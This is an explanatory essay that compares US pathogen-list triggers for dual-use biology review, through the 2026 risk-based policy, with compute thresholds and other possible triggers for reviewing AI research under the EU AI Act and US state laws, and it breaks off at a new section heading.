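# What could play the part of the pathogen list in machine learning: compute thresholds, capability categories, model risk tiers and datasets as triggers for research review

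## How a list of pathogens starts a research review

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results can be used for harm as well as good. A study of how an influenza virus spreads between mammals may help a health agency prepare for a pandemic, but it may also help someone cause one. Much of biology is dual-use to some degree, so a government that wants to review the dangerous part needs a way to choose which projects to examine. From 2012, the United States required a hazard review for any project that used one of a few listed pathogens or toxins, but usually not for other projects. A risk-based policy replaced this arrangement in July 2026, but the list remains the obvious model for how a review of machine learning research might begin.

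The US policies aimed at a narrower class, dual-use research of concern, or DURC. *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014), the official National Institutes of Health guide to the first two policies, defines DURC as life-sciences research that can reasonably be expected, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply. The misuse must pose a significant threat, with broad potential consequences, to public health and safety, crops, animals, the environment, materiel or national security. The third policy, *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), kept most of that wording but replaced "directly" with "with no, or only minor, modification" and dropped "broad", which probably widens the class a little.

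Both versions of the definition depend on how someone could misuse the results, and neither names an organism. Two competent biologists can disagree about potential misuse for a long time, but they can settle in a minute whether a laboratory's freezer holds anthrax.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

In 2011 and 2012, NIH-funded studies on the respiratory transmission of H5N1 avian influenza raised concern about accidents with altered pathogens and about publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The first DURC policy, issued in March 2012, required federal funding agencies to look for research covered by the policy in the projects they paid for. The second, issued in September 2014, required universities, companies and other institutions with federal life-sciences money to identify the same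 kinds of research themselves, including in their privately funded work with the same agents.

Both policies used the same list of 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola and Marburg viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the two smallpox viruses, botulinum neurotoxin, highly pathogenic avian influenza and foot-and-mouth disease. The government deliberately kept the list short. NIH explained that this kind of oversight was new to many institutions, so the policies began with the work with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the greatest potential for mass casualties or devastating economic damage.

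All 15 were also select agents, so federal law already regulated who could possess, use and transfer them. The select agent rules require staff checks and physical security but do not cover research information, a gap the DURC policies were meant to fill. The overlap also helped in practice, because a laboratory working with a listed agent already had legal duties for that agent and could hardly claim to be unaware of it.

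A list of seven experimental effects accompanied the list of agents. The table matches them with the nine outcomes the government used in 2024. The matching is approximate because the later wording splits some of the earlier effects in two.

| Effect in the 2012 and 2014 policies | Closest outcomes in Category 1 of the 2024 policy |
|---|---|
| Enhances the harmful consequences of the agent or toxin | Increases virulence, or conveys it to a non-pathogen; increases a toxin's toxicity, or produces a novel toxin |
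| Disrupts immunity or immunisation without clinical or agricultural justification | Disrupts pre-existing immunity |
| Confers resistance to useful treatments or preventives, or helps the agent evade detection | Increases resistance to treatments or preventives; makes the agent harder to detect |
| Increases stability, transmissibility or ease of dissemination | Increases transmissibility; increases stability or ease of dissemination |
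| Alters the range of hosts or tissues that the agent infects | The same |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | The same |
| Generates or reconstitutes an eradicated or extinct listed agent | None (the government moved this to the stricter Category 2) |

Under the 2014 policy, an investigator whose work directly involved a listed agent had to refer that work to an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people. An existing biosafety committee could serve as this entity. Only officially recognised weakened strains were exempt. NIH called the conditions for referral "triggers". A trigger is a stated condition that requires a hazard review of any project that meets it, but does not decide the review's outcome.

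In 2014, using a listed agent was enough to start a review. The investigator also gave an opinion on whether any of the seven listed effects applied, but had to refer the project even if none seemed to. The committee then checked whether the project used a listed agent and whether anyone could reasonably anticipate a listed effect. If both were true, it moved on to the harder question of whether the work met the definition of DURC. If it did, the institution had 90 days to draft a plan for reducing the risks, and the funder had another 60 days to finalise it.

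Even a finding of DURC did not forbid the research or its publication. NIH expected that institutions could manage the risks of most such projects and that the work would go ahead.

### A longer list and a narrower duty to refer

The 2024 policy had an effective date of 6 May 2025, though its start was in doubt before then: a White House memorandum of January 2025 told agencies to consider postponing rules not yet in force, as the Congressional Research Service noted that March. The policy divided research in two. Category 2 took in a small set of experiments that could produce or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and these needed review by a federal department as well as by the funder. Category 1 was the successor to the older DURC policies. Research fell into it only if it met all of three criteria:

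1. It involves one or more of the listed agents and toxins.
2. It results in one of the nine listed outcomes, or can reasonably be anticipated to do so.
3. The institution or the funder judges, on current understanding, that it is DURC.

Here, an outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if people with relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The US government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) adds that the outcome need not be the most likely one, or even more likely than not. An outcome that experts think is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

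The agent list grew much longer and came to include every select agent, every pathogen in NIH's Risk Group 4 (serious or lethal human disease, usually with no treatment) and most of Risk Group 3 (serious or lethal disease for which treatment may exist). The US government left out some Risk Group 3 pathogens, including HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium, reasoning that these generally had several safeguards, such as being treatable with more than one class of drug or being difficult to grow. The resulting checklist has 92 entries.

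The list required judgement in some cases years before it was replaced. Some entries cannot simply be looked up, such as "Hemorrhagic fever agents and viruses as yet undefined". For human pathogens without a Risk Group, the investigator had to go by the recommended level of laboratory containment. If a newly emerging pathogen had no recommended level, the institution had to assess the risk itself.

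The list got longer, but an investigator now had to notify the funder and the committee only if both a listed agent and a listed outcome applied. The second condition was presumably meant to offset the longer list. With SARS-CoV-2 and West Nile virus on it, referral based on the agent alone would have sent committees a lot of routine work.

Two scenarios in the guidance show how the list affected which projects had to be reviewed. In one, an investigator selects for adenoviruses that resist a drug still in clinical trials. Resistance to treatment is a listed outcome, but adenovirus is not a listed agent, so the investigator has no duty to tell anyone, but asks the committee anyway. In the other, an investigator does much the same with yellow fever virus and experimental antivirals. This project must go to the committee because yellow fever virus is on the list.

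Yet the two drug-resistance experiments may well end the same way. The adenovirus committee finds no need for extra precautions, because the work does not affect resistance to any approved treatment. The yellow fever committee may put the antiviral experiments outside Category 1, because no approved treatment for yellow fever exists. It would take a different view of the part of the project that selects for variants able to escape vaccine-induced immunity. The list determined who had to ask whether a project was DURC, but a pathogen's presence on it did not make either project DURC.

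### One project from proposal to decision

An invented case shows the order of events under the 2024 rules as written. A plant pathologist at a state university wants federal money to study *Xanthomonas oryzae*, a bacterium that causes blight in rice and appears on the checklist as an agricultural select agent. In the first part of her proposal, she compares samples that farmers have already sent in. In the second, she alters the bacterium in the laboratory to learn what allows it to infect rice varieties bred to resist it.

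She makes the first assessment herself. Both parts use a listed agent. The first part changes nothing about the bacterium, so no listed outcome applies. The second might well increase the bacterium's virulence or widen the range of plants it infects. She does not think this is the most likely result, but she cannot call it far-fetched. She therefore flags the second part in her proposal to the funding agency and refers it to her university's review entity.

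The agency looks at scientific merit first. If it is considering paying for the work, it tells the university, and the review entity begins its assessment. The committee confirms the agent and the outcome, then considers questions that no list can answer: how someone could misuse the findings and how soon, whether misuse would take rare skills or equipment, whether the study adds anything to what is already published, and whether growers would have a remedy. If the committee concludes that someone could use the results against a staple crop with only minor modification, the second part is DURC and falls under Category 1.

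The university has 30 days to report this to the agency and 90 days from the committee's determination to send a risk mitigation plan. The plan might include stricter greenhouse containment, regular checks on new results and an agreement about which details to publish. A senior official at the agency decides whether the benefits justify the risks. The agency aims to finish its review within 90 days, and the second part cannot begin until it has approved the plan. After that, the pathologist reports on the work every year. If the committee had decided that the work was not DURC, it would have told the agency, and the matter would normally have ended there.

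If she had chosen a related bacterium that was not on the checklist, she would not have had to notify anyone, however similar the experiments. This is the obvious weakness of a list. Another is that the person who wants the grant makes the first assessment. Agencies can ask for more information about any proposal, but the US government left it to investigators and their institutions to identify such research. The list did help with this second problem, because even a colleague who knew nothing about rice blight could check one of the investigator's answers by comparing the name on the proposal with the checklist.

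### Computational research, which had no list

The 2012 and 2014 DURC policies counted bioinformatics and modelling as life sciences, but NIH made clear that their review requirements did not apply to experiments run entirely on a computer, even when these concerned a listed agent.

Section 6.2.2 of the 2024 US policy goes a little further, recognising that computational models, including artificial intelligence, may contribute to dual-use biological knowledge. It encourages institutions to oversee in silico research, whoever pays for it, that could result in models "directly enabling the design" of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential or of a novel biological agent or toxin. The institution would weigh benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and datasets. The accompanying guidance gives the example of tools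 that predict which genetic changes would make such a pathogen more dangerous, and mentions full, partial or no publication as possible responses.

All of this was voluntary. The same guidance puts in silico research outside the scope of the policy and describes best practice in the field as still under development. Section 6.2.2 also had no list of models, software or datasets, and it did not require investigators to refer projects. A computational biologist who wanted to follow the advice had to start by asking whether the results could do serious harm, the question that the plant pathologist's committee reached last. The biologist might have to answer it before the model existed.

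A machine learning equivalent of the agent list would have to supply that missing first step. Describing the candidates requires a few terms. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, and training sets those numbers using examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data. A biological AI model is trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, instead of general text. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

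Four things could play the part of the pathogen list in machine learning. A compute threshold would trigger a review when a project trains or uses a model whose training compute exceeds a set number of FLOP. A capability category names an area of possible harm, such as biology or cyber, and would trigger a review of research in that area. It resembles the list of outcomes more than the list of agents. A model risk tier is a level that a developer or an authority assigns to a model after assessing what it can do, and research with a model at or above a certain tier would go to reviewers. A list of datasets of concern would name those judged likely to give models trained on them a specific harmful ability. This is the closest to the pathogen list, because a researcher could look up a dataset by name, much as the plant pathologist looks up her bacterium.

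## What makes a good trigger, and why US policy dropped its list in 2026

The agent list is easy to check, but it misses an agent's relatives that are not on it. This strength and weakness suggest seven tests for any trigger, in biology or in machine learning.

1. A person without expert judgement can look it up. A grants clerk can find a bacterium on a checklist, but cannot say whether an experiment is likely to make it more virulent.
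2. The investigator knows the answer when she writes the proposal. She has to choose a virus before she can plan the study. She may learn that she has made it spread more easily only when the animals in the next cage fall ill.
3. An outsider can verify it. An inspector can check what is in a freezer. Nobody can inspect an investigator's sincere belief that drug resistance was unlikely to appear.
4. It catches most hazardous work. The measure is sensitivity, the share of hazardous projects that a trigger catches. Suppose that ten projects in a year could help someone start an epidemic, and that six of them use a listed agent. Sensitivity is then 60%.
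5. It leaves most harmless work alone. The measure is precision, the share of caught projects that are hazardous. If those six are among 200 projects with listed agents, and the rest are diagnostics, vaccine trials and the like, precision is 3%.
6. Researchers cannot easily sidestep it by substitution. A move from a dangerous strain to a harmless one is a success for the trigger. A move to an unlisted relative that is just as dangerous defeats it, even if the researcher had innocent reasons.
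7. Officials can keep it current. They have to notice a new pathogen, agree that it belongs on the list and then amend the list. The 15 agents of 2012 were still the same 15 when SARS-CoV-2 appeared in late 2019.

A more sensitive trigger is usually less precise. A rule that sent every virology project to a committee would miss very little hazardous virology, but the committee would spend nearly all its time on harmless work. Low precision is tolerable if a reviewer can clear a project in ten minutes, but much less so if each one takes a month.

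The agent list does well on the first three tests. On the others the evidence is mostly a handful of well-known cases.

### Hazardous work that the list did not name

In 2001 Ronald Jackson and colleagues, working in Canberra, reported an experiment with mousepox virus in the *Journal of Virology*. They hoped to control mouse plagues with a virus that would make mice infertile. Their altered virus instead killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some the team had vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the fear was that someone might alter smallpox in the same way.

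Mousepox virus was not a select agent in 2001, and the government left it off the DURC list it drew up in 2012. An American university repeating the work under the 2014 policy would therefore have had no duty to refer it for review, even though the result clearly fits one of the listed effects, the disruption of immunity.

A trigger based on outcomes might not have covered the project either, because the team had not set out to defeat immunity. Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued in the same journal later that year that earlier research had made the result predictable. If they were right, a specialist reading the proposal could have identified the risk, which a clerk with a checklist could not have done.

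The horsepox case fits the list less well. In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans described in *PLOS ONE* how they had made infectious horsepox virus from synthetic DNA to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Scientists believed that horsepox had probably died out in nature. Critics objected that the published account could help someone recreate smallpox, which is both a listed agent and a select agent. Horsepox virus was neither. The 2014 policy included reconstituting an extinct agent among its seven effects, but only for agents on the list, so it did not cover the project.

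Adding horsepox to the list would have fixed only part of this. The laboratory was in Canada and a private company paid for the work, so a US funding policy would not have applied. The journal's dual-use committee examined the manuscript, but by then the virus existed. Critics worried mainly that the method would carry over from an unlisted virus to a listed one, a risk that a list of names handles badly. The same problem arises in machine learning when someone develops a training technique on harmless data and someone else applies it to harmful data.

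The US government treated coronaviruses inconsistently. The virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak became a select agent in 2012, so laboratories needed federal registration to hold it, but it was not among the 15 agents that triggered a DURC review. The MERS virus, identified in 2012, was on neither list. The Obama administration's 2014 funding pause on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, covered MERS, SARS and influenza viruses, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine. The pause began that October, a month after the government issued a DURC policy that named neither coronavirus. Some of the research that officials considered risky enough to stop funding would therefore not have required a review under the DURC list.

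SARS-CoV-2 was not added to the list of 15 either, and first appeared on the longer checklist of 2024. The select agent rules never covered the ordinary virus, but from 2021 they covered certain laboratory-made hybrids of it and the older SARS virus.

These cases are not enough to estimate the list's sensitivity. People remember them because they are notorious, and nobody seems to have counted the hazardous projects that the list caught or the ones that never became famous. But the misses are the kind one would expect from a list of names. Mousepox and horsepox are close relatives of a listed virus, and MERS and SARS-CoV-2 were new when they mattered most.

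One possible fix was to define select agents by genetic sequence instead of by name. Laboratories can order DNA and assemble part of a virus, or a modified version of it, and a name alone doesn't make clear whether the result is still the listed agent. *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), a report from the US National Research Council, concluded that scientists could not reliably predict from sequence alone whether an organism was dangerous enough to list, and would not be able to in the foreseeable future. The harm a pathogen does also depends on its host and surroundings.

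The committee did think sequence could have a narrower use. Experts would still choose the agents by what they do, and a sequence-based classification could then determine whether a given piece of DNA belonged to one of them. This would define each listed agent more clearly, making it easier to check whether DNA was covered and harder to avoid the list through small modifications, but it would not catch a dangerous organism that nobody had listed. The finding predates today's biological AI models and may no longer hold for every property. Still, it is a reason for caution about judging the hazard of a model or a dataset directly from its contents.

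### The policy of July 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement for the 2024 policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and was released on 28 July. In the definitions section, the government calls the policy "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

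The policy replaces the checklist with a definition of "biological agents" taken largely from a criminal statute. The definition covers any microorganism, infectious material such as prions, or natural, engineered or synthetic component of these that can cause death, disease or other harm in a living organism. It also covers any of these that can spoil food, water, equipment or materials, or damage natural resources, and it includes toxins of biological origin. Read literally, it includes bread mould, because mould spoils food. The plant pathologist who switched from her rice bacterium to an unlisted relative would now be working with a biological agent in either case.

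Two further conditions narrow the scope. The first is that the research has one of seven outcomes, which are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. A footnote now counts creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, as making an agent more harmful. Reconstituting an extinct agent now counts even if the agent isn't listed, so the horsepox experiment would now fit.

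The second condition is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The government's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The consequences can also include information hazards, or harm from what people learn.

Federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is research that meets the second condition and also seeks or achieves one of the outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of it. This ban is a bigger change than the loss of the list, because under the DURC policies a finding of concern led to a plan for managing the risk, and the work usually went ahead. Research that only has the potential for such an outcome goes to the institution's review entity and then to a single national review body. Agencies can fund it if the national body finds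 no dangerous gain-of-function research in it.

With no list to consult, the investigator must first decide whether her project meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing before applying for federal money. Her institution certifies the application, and the agency is supposed to look for anything she has missed. The national body may then randomly audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, the signed statements that a project is not of the dangerous kind. There is no minimum, so a wrong negative attestation has at most a one-in-four chance of an audit in a given year. The penalties are heavy by the standards of research policy and include loss of current funding and up to five years without federal life-sciences money.

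Even after the award, an investigator must stop work at once if it may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, and must tell her institution and the agency within 24 hours. The mousepox experiment needed a rule like this because the problem became apparent only in the results.

Measured against the seven tests, the two approaches have nearly opposite strengths.

| Test | List of 15 agents | July 2026 definition |
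|---|---|---|
| Look-up without expertise | Yes | No; someone must judge both outcome and consequences |
| Known at the proposal | Yes | Partly; the investigator has to forecast results |
| Outsider can verify | Yes, for the agent | Weakly; an auditor can only judge the project again |
| Sensitivity | Missed mousepox, horsepox and most coronavirus work | Probably higher, for federally funded work |
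| Precision | Low if the agent alone is enough | Unknown; depends on how people read "significant" |
| Hard to sidestep | No; unlisted relatives escape | Better for organisms, but careful wording may help a project escape |
| Kept current | Only by amendment | New pathogens count at once; officials review the policy at least every four years |

The new policy still uses lists. It leaves the select agent regulations and their list unchanged, and it requires four senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, to publish a new list of "entities of concern". Agencies may not fund life-sciences research in listed countries or research abroad by listed institutions and individuals. A clerk can check whether a partner is on the new list.

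### Whether the new standard is clearer

The government justifies the change partly as a simplification. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the health department's emergency arm, writes on its page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy combines several "complex and subjective policies" into "a single, clear standard". The old rules did overlap, as the Congressional Research Service had described, and some applied only to select agents while others applied only to federally funded work. But the pathogen list was the one part of the DURC policies that did not depend on anybody's opinion, so it is odd to call those policies "subjective" while removing it.

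The better argument against a list is about what it leaves out. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, Cobb (2026) contrasts the older frameworks, "built around a limited list of regulated pathogens", with one centred on the potential consequences of research. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, gave a related reason in a newspaper article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), saying that the whole biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks. Under the list, a laboratory with no listed agent could reasonably conclude that it didn't need to do so.

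NIH is proposing a similar change to its main biosafety guidelines. They currently apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so the trigger is a laboratory technique. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft replacement that would cover all biohazards. NIH hopes it would also reduce red tape for low-risk research.

Researchers have mostly objected to the policy's breadth. The American Society for Microbiology complained that it "broadly defines several categories of research" whose loss would impede the response to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Part of this complaint is about the ban itself, and a more precise trigger would not address that part. But breadth matters more when the penalty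 for falling within the definition is a loss of funding.

The best evidence on how institutions cope with loose definitions comes from the 2024 policy. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, Cambridge University Press, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop held in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024, seven months before that policy was due to take effect. The 45 participants were biosafety officers, compliance staff, scientists and others from universities, medical institutes and federal laboratories. The organisers invited them through professional networks, aiming for a mix of roles and institutions, and assigned them at random to small discussion groups. The team then coded more than 200,000 words of transcript by theme.

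Most participants seemed to accept that the policy had a sound purpose, but they disliked having to work out what it covered. One asked how anyone was meant to define "directly" or "reasonably". Others wanted case studies of real research that had worried the government, and someone to call with questions. Several expected institutions to interpret the same rule differently.

One participant objected to the outcome "alter the host range or tropism" because researchers on campus did this all the time with moderate-risk organisms, and reviewing every *E. coli* project would be a lot of work. This worry was mostly misplaced under Category 1 of the 2024 policy, because an outcome counted only if the agent was on the checklist, and ordinary laboratory *E. coli* was not. A second participant guessed that the government "really" meant only the more dangerous risk groups, which is roughly what the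 policy provided. So even professionals could overlook the list while it was in force. Since the list was dropped in July 2026, the first participant's concern has been reasonable, because many strains of *E. coli* can cause disease and only someone's judgment of the societal consequences keeps routine work with them out of review.

The participants were not simply asking for longer lists, though. One said that a list would help because people need guidance, but could backfire, so that "things that are outside the list are now automatically okay". Another predicted that investigators would "become wordsmiths" and learn to describe their projects in ways that avoided review. This is another form of substitution, in which investigators change the wording instead of the organism, and a trigger that depends on judgement is probably more open to it than a checklist.

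The study has clear limits as evidence. The participants had not yet applied the policy, they would have had to do the extra work, and two of the three authors helped moderate the small groups. Gillum and colleagues also did not measure the inconsistency that participants feared, which they could have done by giving different people the same project and seeing how often they disagreed. The study is good evidence that the people who run reviews find such definitions hard to use, but it does not show how many projects they would get wrong.

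### Purely computational research

Under the new policy, the treatment of computational work depends mainly on whether the proposal also includes laboratory work. The policy applies if a proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent in a way that meets one of the definitions, even if the agent was designed on a computer. "Purely computational" research may develop models and software, or even use them to design novel biological agents. The U.S. Government does not prohibit such research unless it involves an entity of concern, which means a listed country, institution or person.

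When the government replaced the 2024 policy, it dropped the policy's voluntary advice on such research. Instead, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene an interagency group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

Waiting until someone proposes to make something is reasonable, since a design on a computer cannot infect anybody. A similar idea lies behind an open letter, reported by Nextgov, in which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. But a funding agency sees only the laboratory work that people ask it to pay for, so it would miss someone who downloads a published model and takes it to a private laboratory.

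Computational biologists whose work is not prohibited may still have to sign an attestation. The government's definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics, and institutions with federal life-sciences funding must evaluate all such research against the policy's definitions. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) says the policy applies to all life-sciences research, including in silico work, which is a plausible reading. However, both gain-of-function definitions refer to research "with a biological agent", and it is unclear whether work with a model trained on viral sequences counts as that.

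Agency guidance could settle the point. The policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue it, until 17 November 2026, and a separate clause allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027, for department-specific guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice that accompanied the release, repeats the 120-day deadline and keeps potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects on hold until NIH has its own requirements. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page still described the same hold in September.

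The agencies appear not to have published their guidance by the first deadline. A round-up by the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, describes the policy but mentions no guidance, though it could easily have missed a document issued that week. For now, computational biologists have no official explanation of how a definition written for organisms applies to a model.

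## Training-compute thresholds: what they measure and what they set off

Without a list of pathogens, US biologists now have to judge the hazard of their own projects before anyone else does. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have tried a simpler test for AI. If a model's training compute exceeds a set threshold, its developer has extra duties. A grants clerk could check a model's compute against the threshold as easily as she could look up a bacterium on a list, provided someone had calculated the compute correctly.

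### Working out the number

A language model's training compute depends mainly on its size and on how much text it trains on. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the two halves of a training step. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

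Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 75 times as much. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those N should be the number used per token.

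Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, without knowing N or D. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), its non-binding interpretation of the EU AI Act, allow either method. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 chips.

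### What goes into the count

Both methods are easy to apply to pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its general abilities. Most developers then do much more work on the model, and there is no agreed standard for how much of it to count.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research on how compute relates to performance mostly concerns pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was 14%. They also point out that many people fine-tune the same model, often outside the company that made it, and that measuring again each time would be impractical.

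It is now harder to argue that reinforcement learning uses too little compute to count towards a threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training favours whatever scored well. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI presented a chart in which this stage took about as much compute as pre-training. The chart is the company's own, but if it is even roughly right, counting only pre-training would miss about half the total.

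The EU counts training compute cumulatively. Under the European Commission's guidance, a developer includes any compute that directly changes the model's parameters. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore count, but training a separate model to score outputs does not. The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training examples produced by a model, also counts unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer who generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

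Distillation, which trains one model (usually a small one) to imitate another, leaves a larger gap. The Commission lets the developer leave out the compute used to train the original, so a small model can gain abilities that took 10^26 FLOP to create while its own total stays far lower. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a separate clause for distilled models to address this.

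None of these totals includes the compute used to run the finished model. A single request takes very little compute compared with training. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, notes that all the requests to a popular system can together use several orders of magnitude more compute than its training did. More important for hazard, a user can often get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer.

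### The thresholds in law

Four general thresholds have appeared in law or in executive orders. Three of them still stand.

| Measure | Threshold | Main duties for the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
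| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Tell the government about training; report on the security of the model; share safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents; publish a safety framework if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
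| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The executive order also had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's compute total, like the EU's, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The EU postponed several other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The compute threshold itself may change. The Commission listed a review of it among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported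 that by April it had not committed to an update.

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training begins. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, for instance with test results showing that the model is well behind the most advanced ones, but must meet the duties for systemic-risk models in the meantime. Safeguards don't count as grounds for rebuttal, because the Commission regards a dangerous model as dangerous even if its safeguards are good. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

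A second, lower threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The Commission's rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The 7-billion-parameter model above falls just short of the compute figure. A model that only forecasts weather or plays chess is outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model that only designs proteins presumably is too.

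Anyone who modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If they don't know that figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

This is a very high bar for fine-tuning. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens can change its behaviour a great deal, but takes about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, one 500,000th of the amount that would make the person responsible. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

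### Duties on models and developers, not on papers

None of these measures requires anyone to review a research paper or proposal. The two state laws regulate the companies that train very large models, and the executive order did much the same. The EU's duties apply model by model to the "provider", the person or organisation that places the model on the EU market.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free, but only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. A university group that releases a model alongside a paper may therefore be outside the rules, depending on how one reads "commercial".

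The European Commission seems to have wanted this result. When it consulted on the guidelines, its list of example models included several trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. It later removed them and changed the threshold for general-purpose models, explaining that academic groups and non-profits had trained those models purely for research and that the models didn't represent what the Act should cover.

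The counting rules also leave research out in another way. A developer need not count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and the Commission's examples include exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. This makes sense for measuring one model, but a paper passes on exactly these lessons. Suppose a laboratory experiments on small models, using perhaps 10^21 FLOP in total, finds a cheap way to teach a model to break into computer networks, and publishes the method. These measures don't require anyone to look at the paper, and a company that later adopts the method does not add the laboratory's compute to its own total.

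A research funder could still use the EU's threshold as a trigger for review. This would be a new rule, and the funder would have to justify it by the features of compute as a measure.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the fullest defence of compute thresholds. Their argument is about regulating general-purpose models, and its main steps are these:

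1. More training compute generally makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can generally do more harm.
2. Compute is a single number that developers can calculate cheaply.
3. Developers can estimate it before training starts.
4. Outsiders can verify it without seeing a company's secrets.
5. Other measures, such as capability tests, track risk more closely, but they take more work and nobody can run them before a model exists.
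6. Regulators should therefore use compute as a first filter, to find the models that deserve a closer look, and should generally rely on other evidence when deciding what safeguards to require.

The main critic is Sara Hooker, who led the research group Cohere For AI when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes her argument for an audience of policymakers. Cohere develops AI models and has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them, but most of the evidence it cites is public research.

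#### Does compute track capability and harm?

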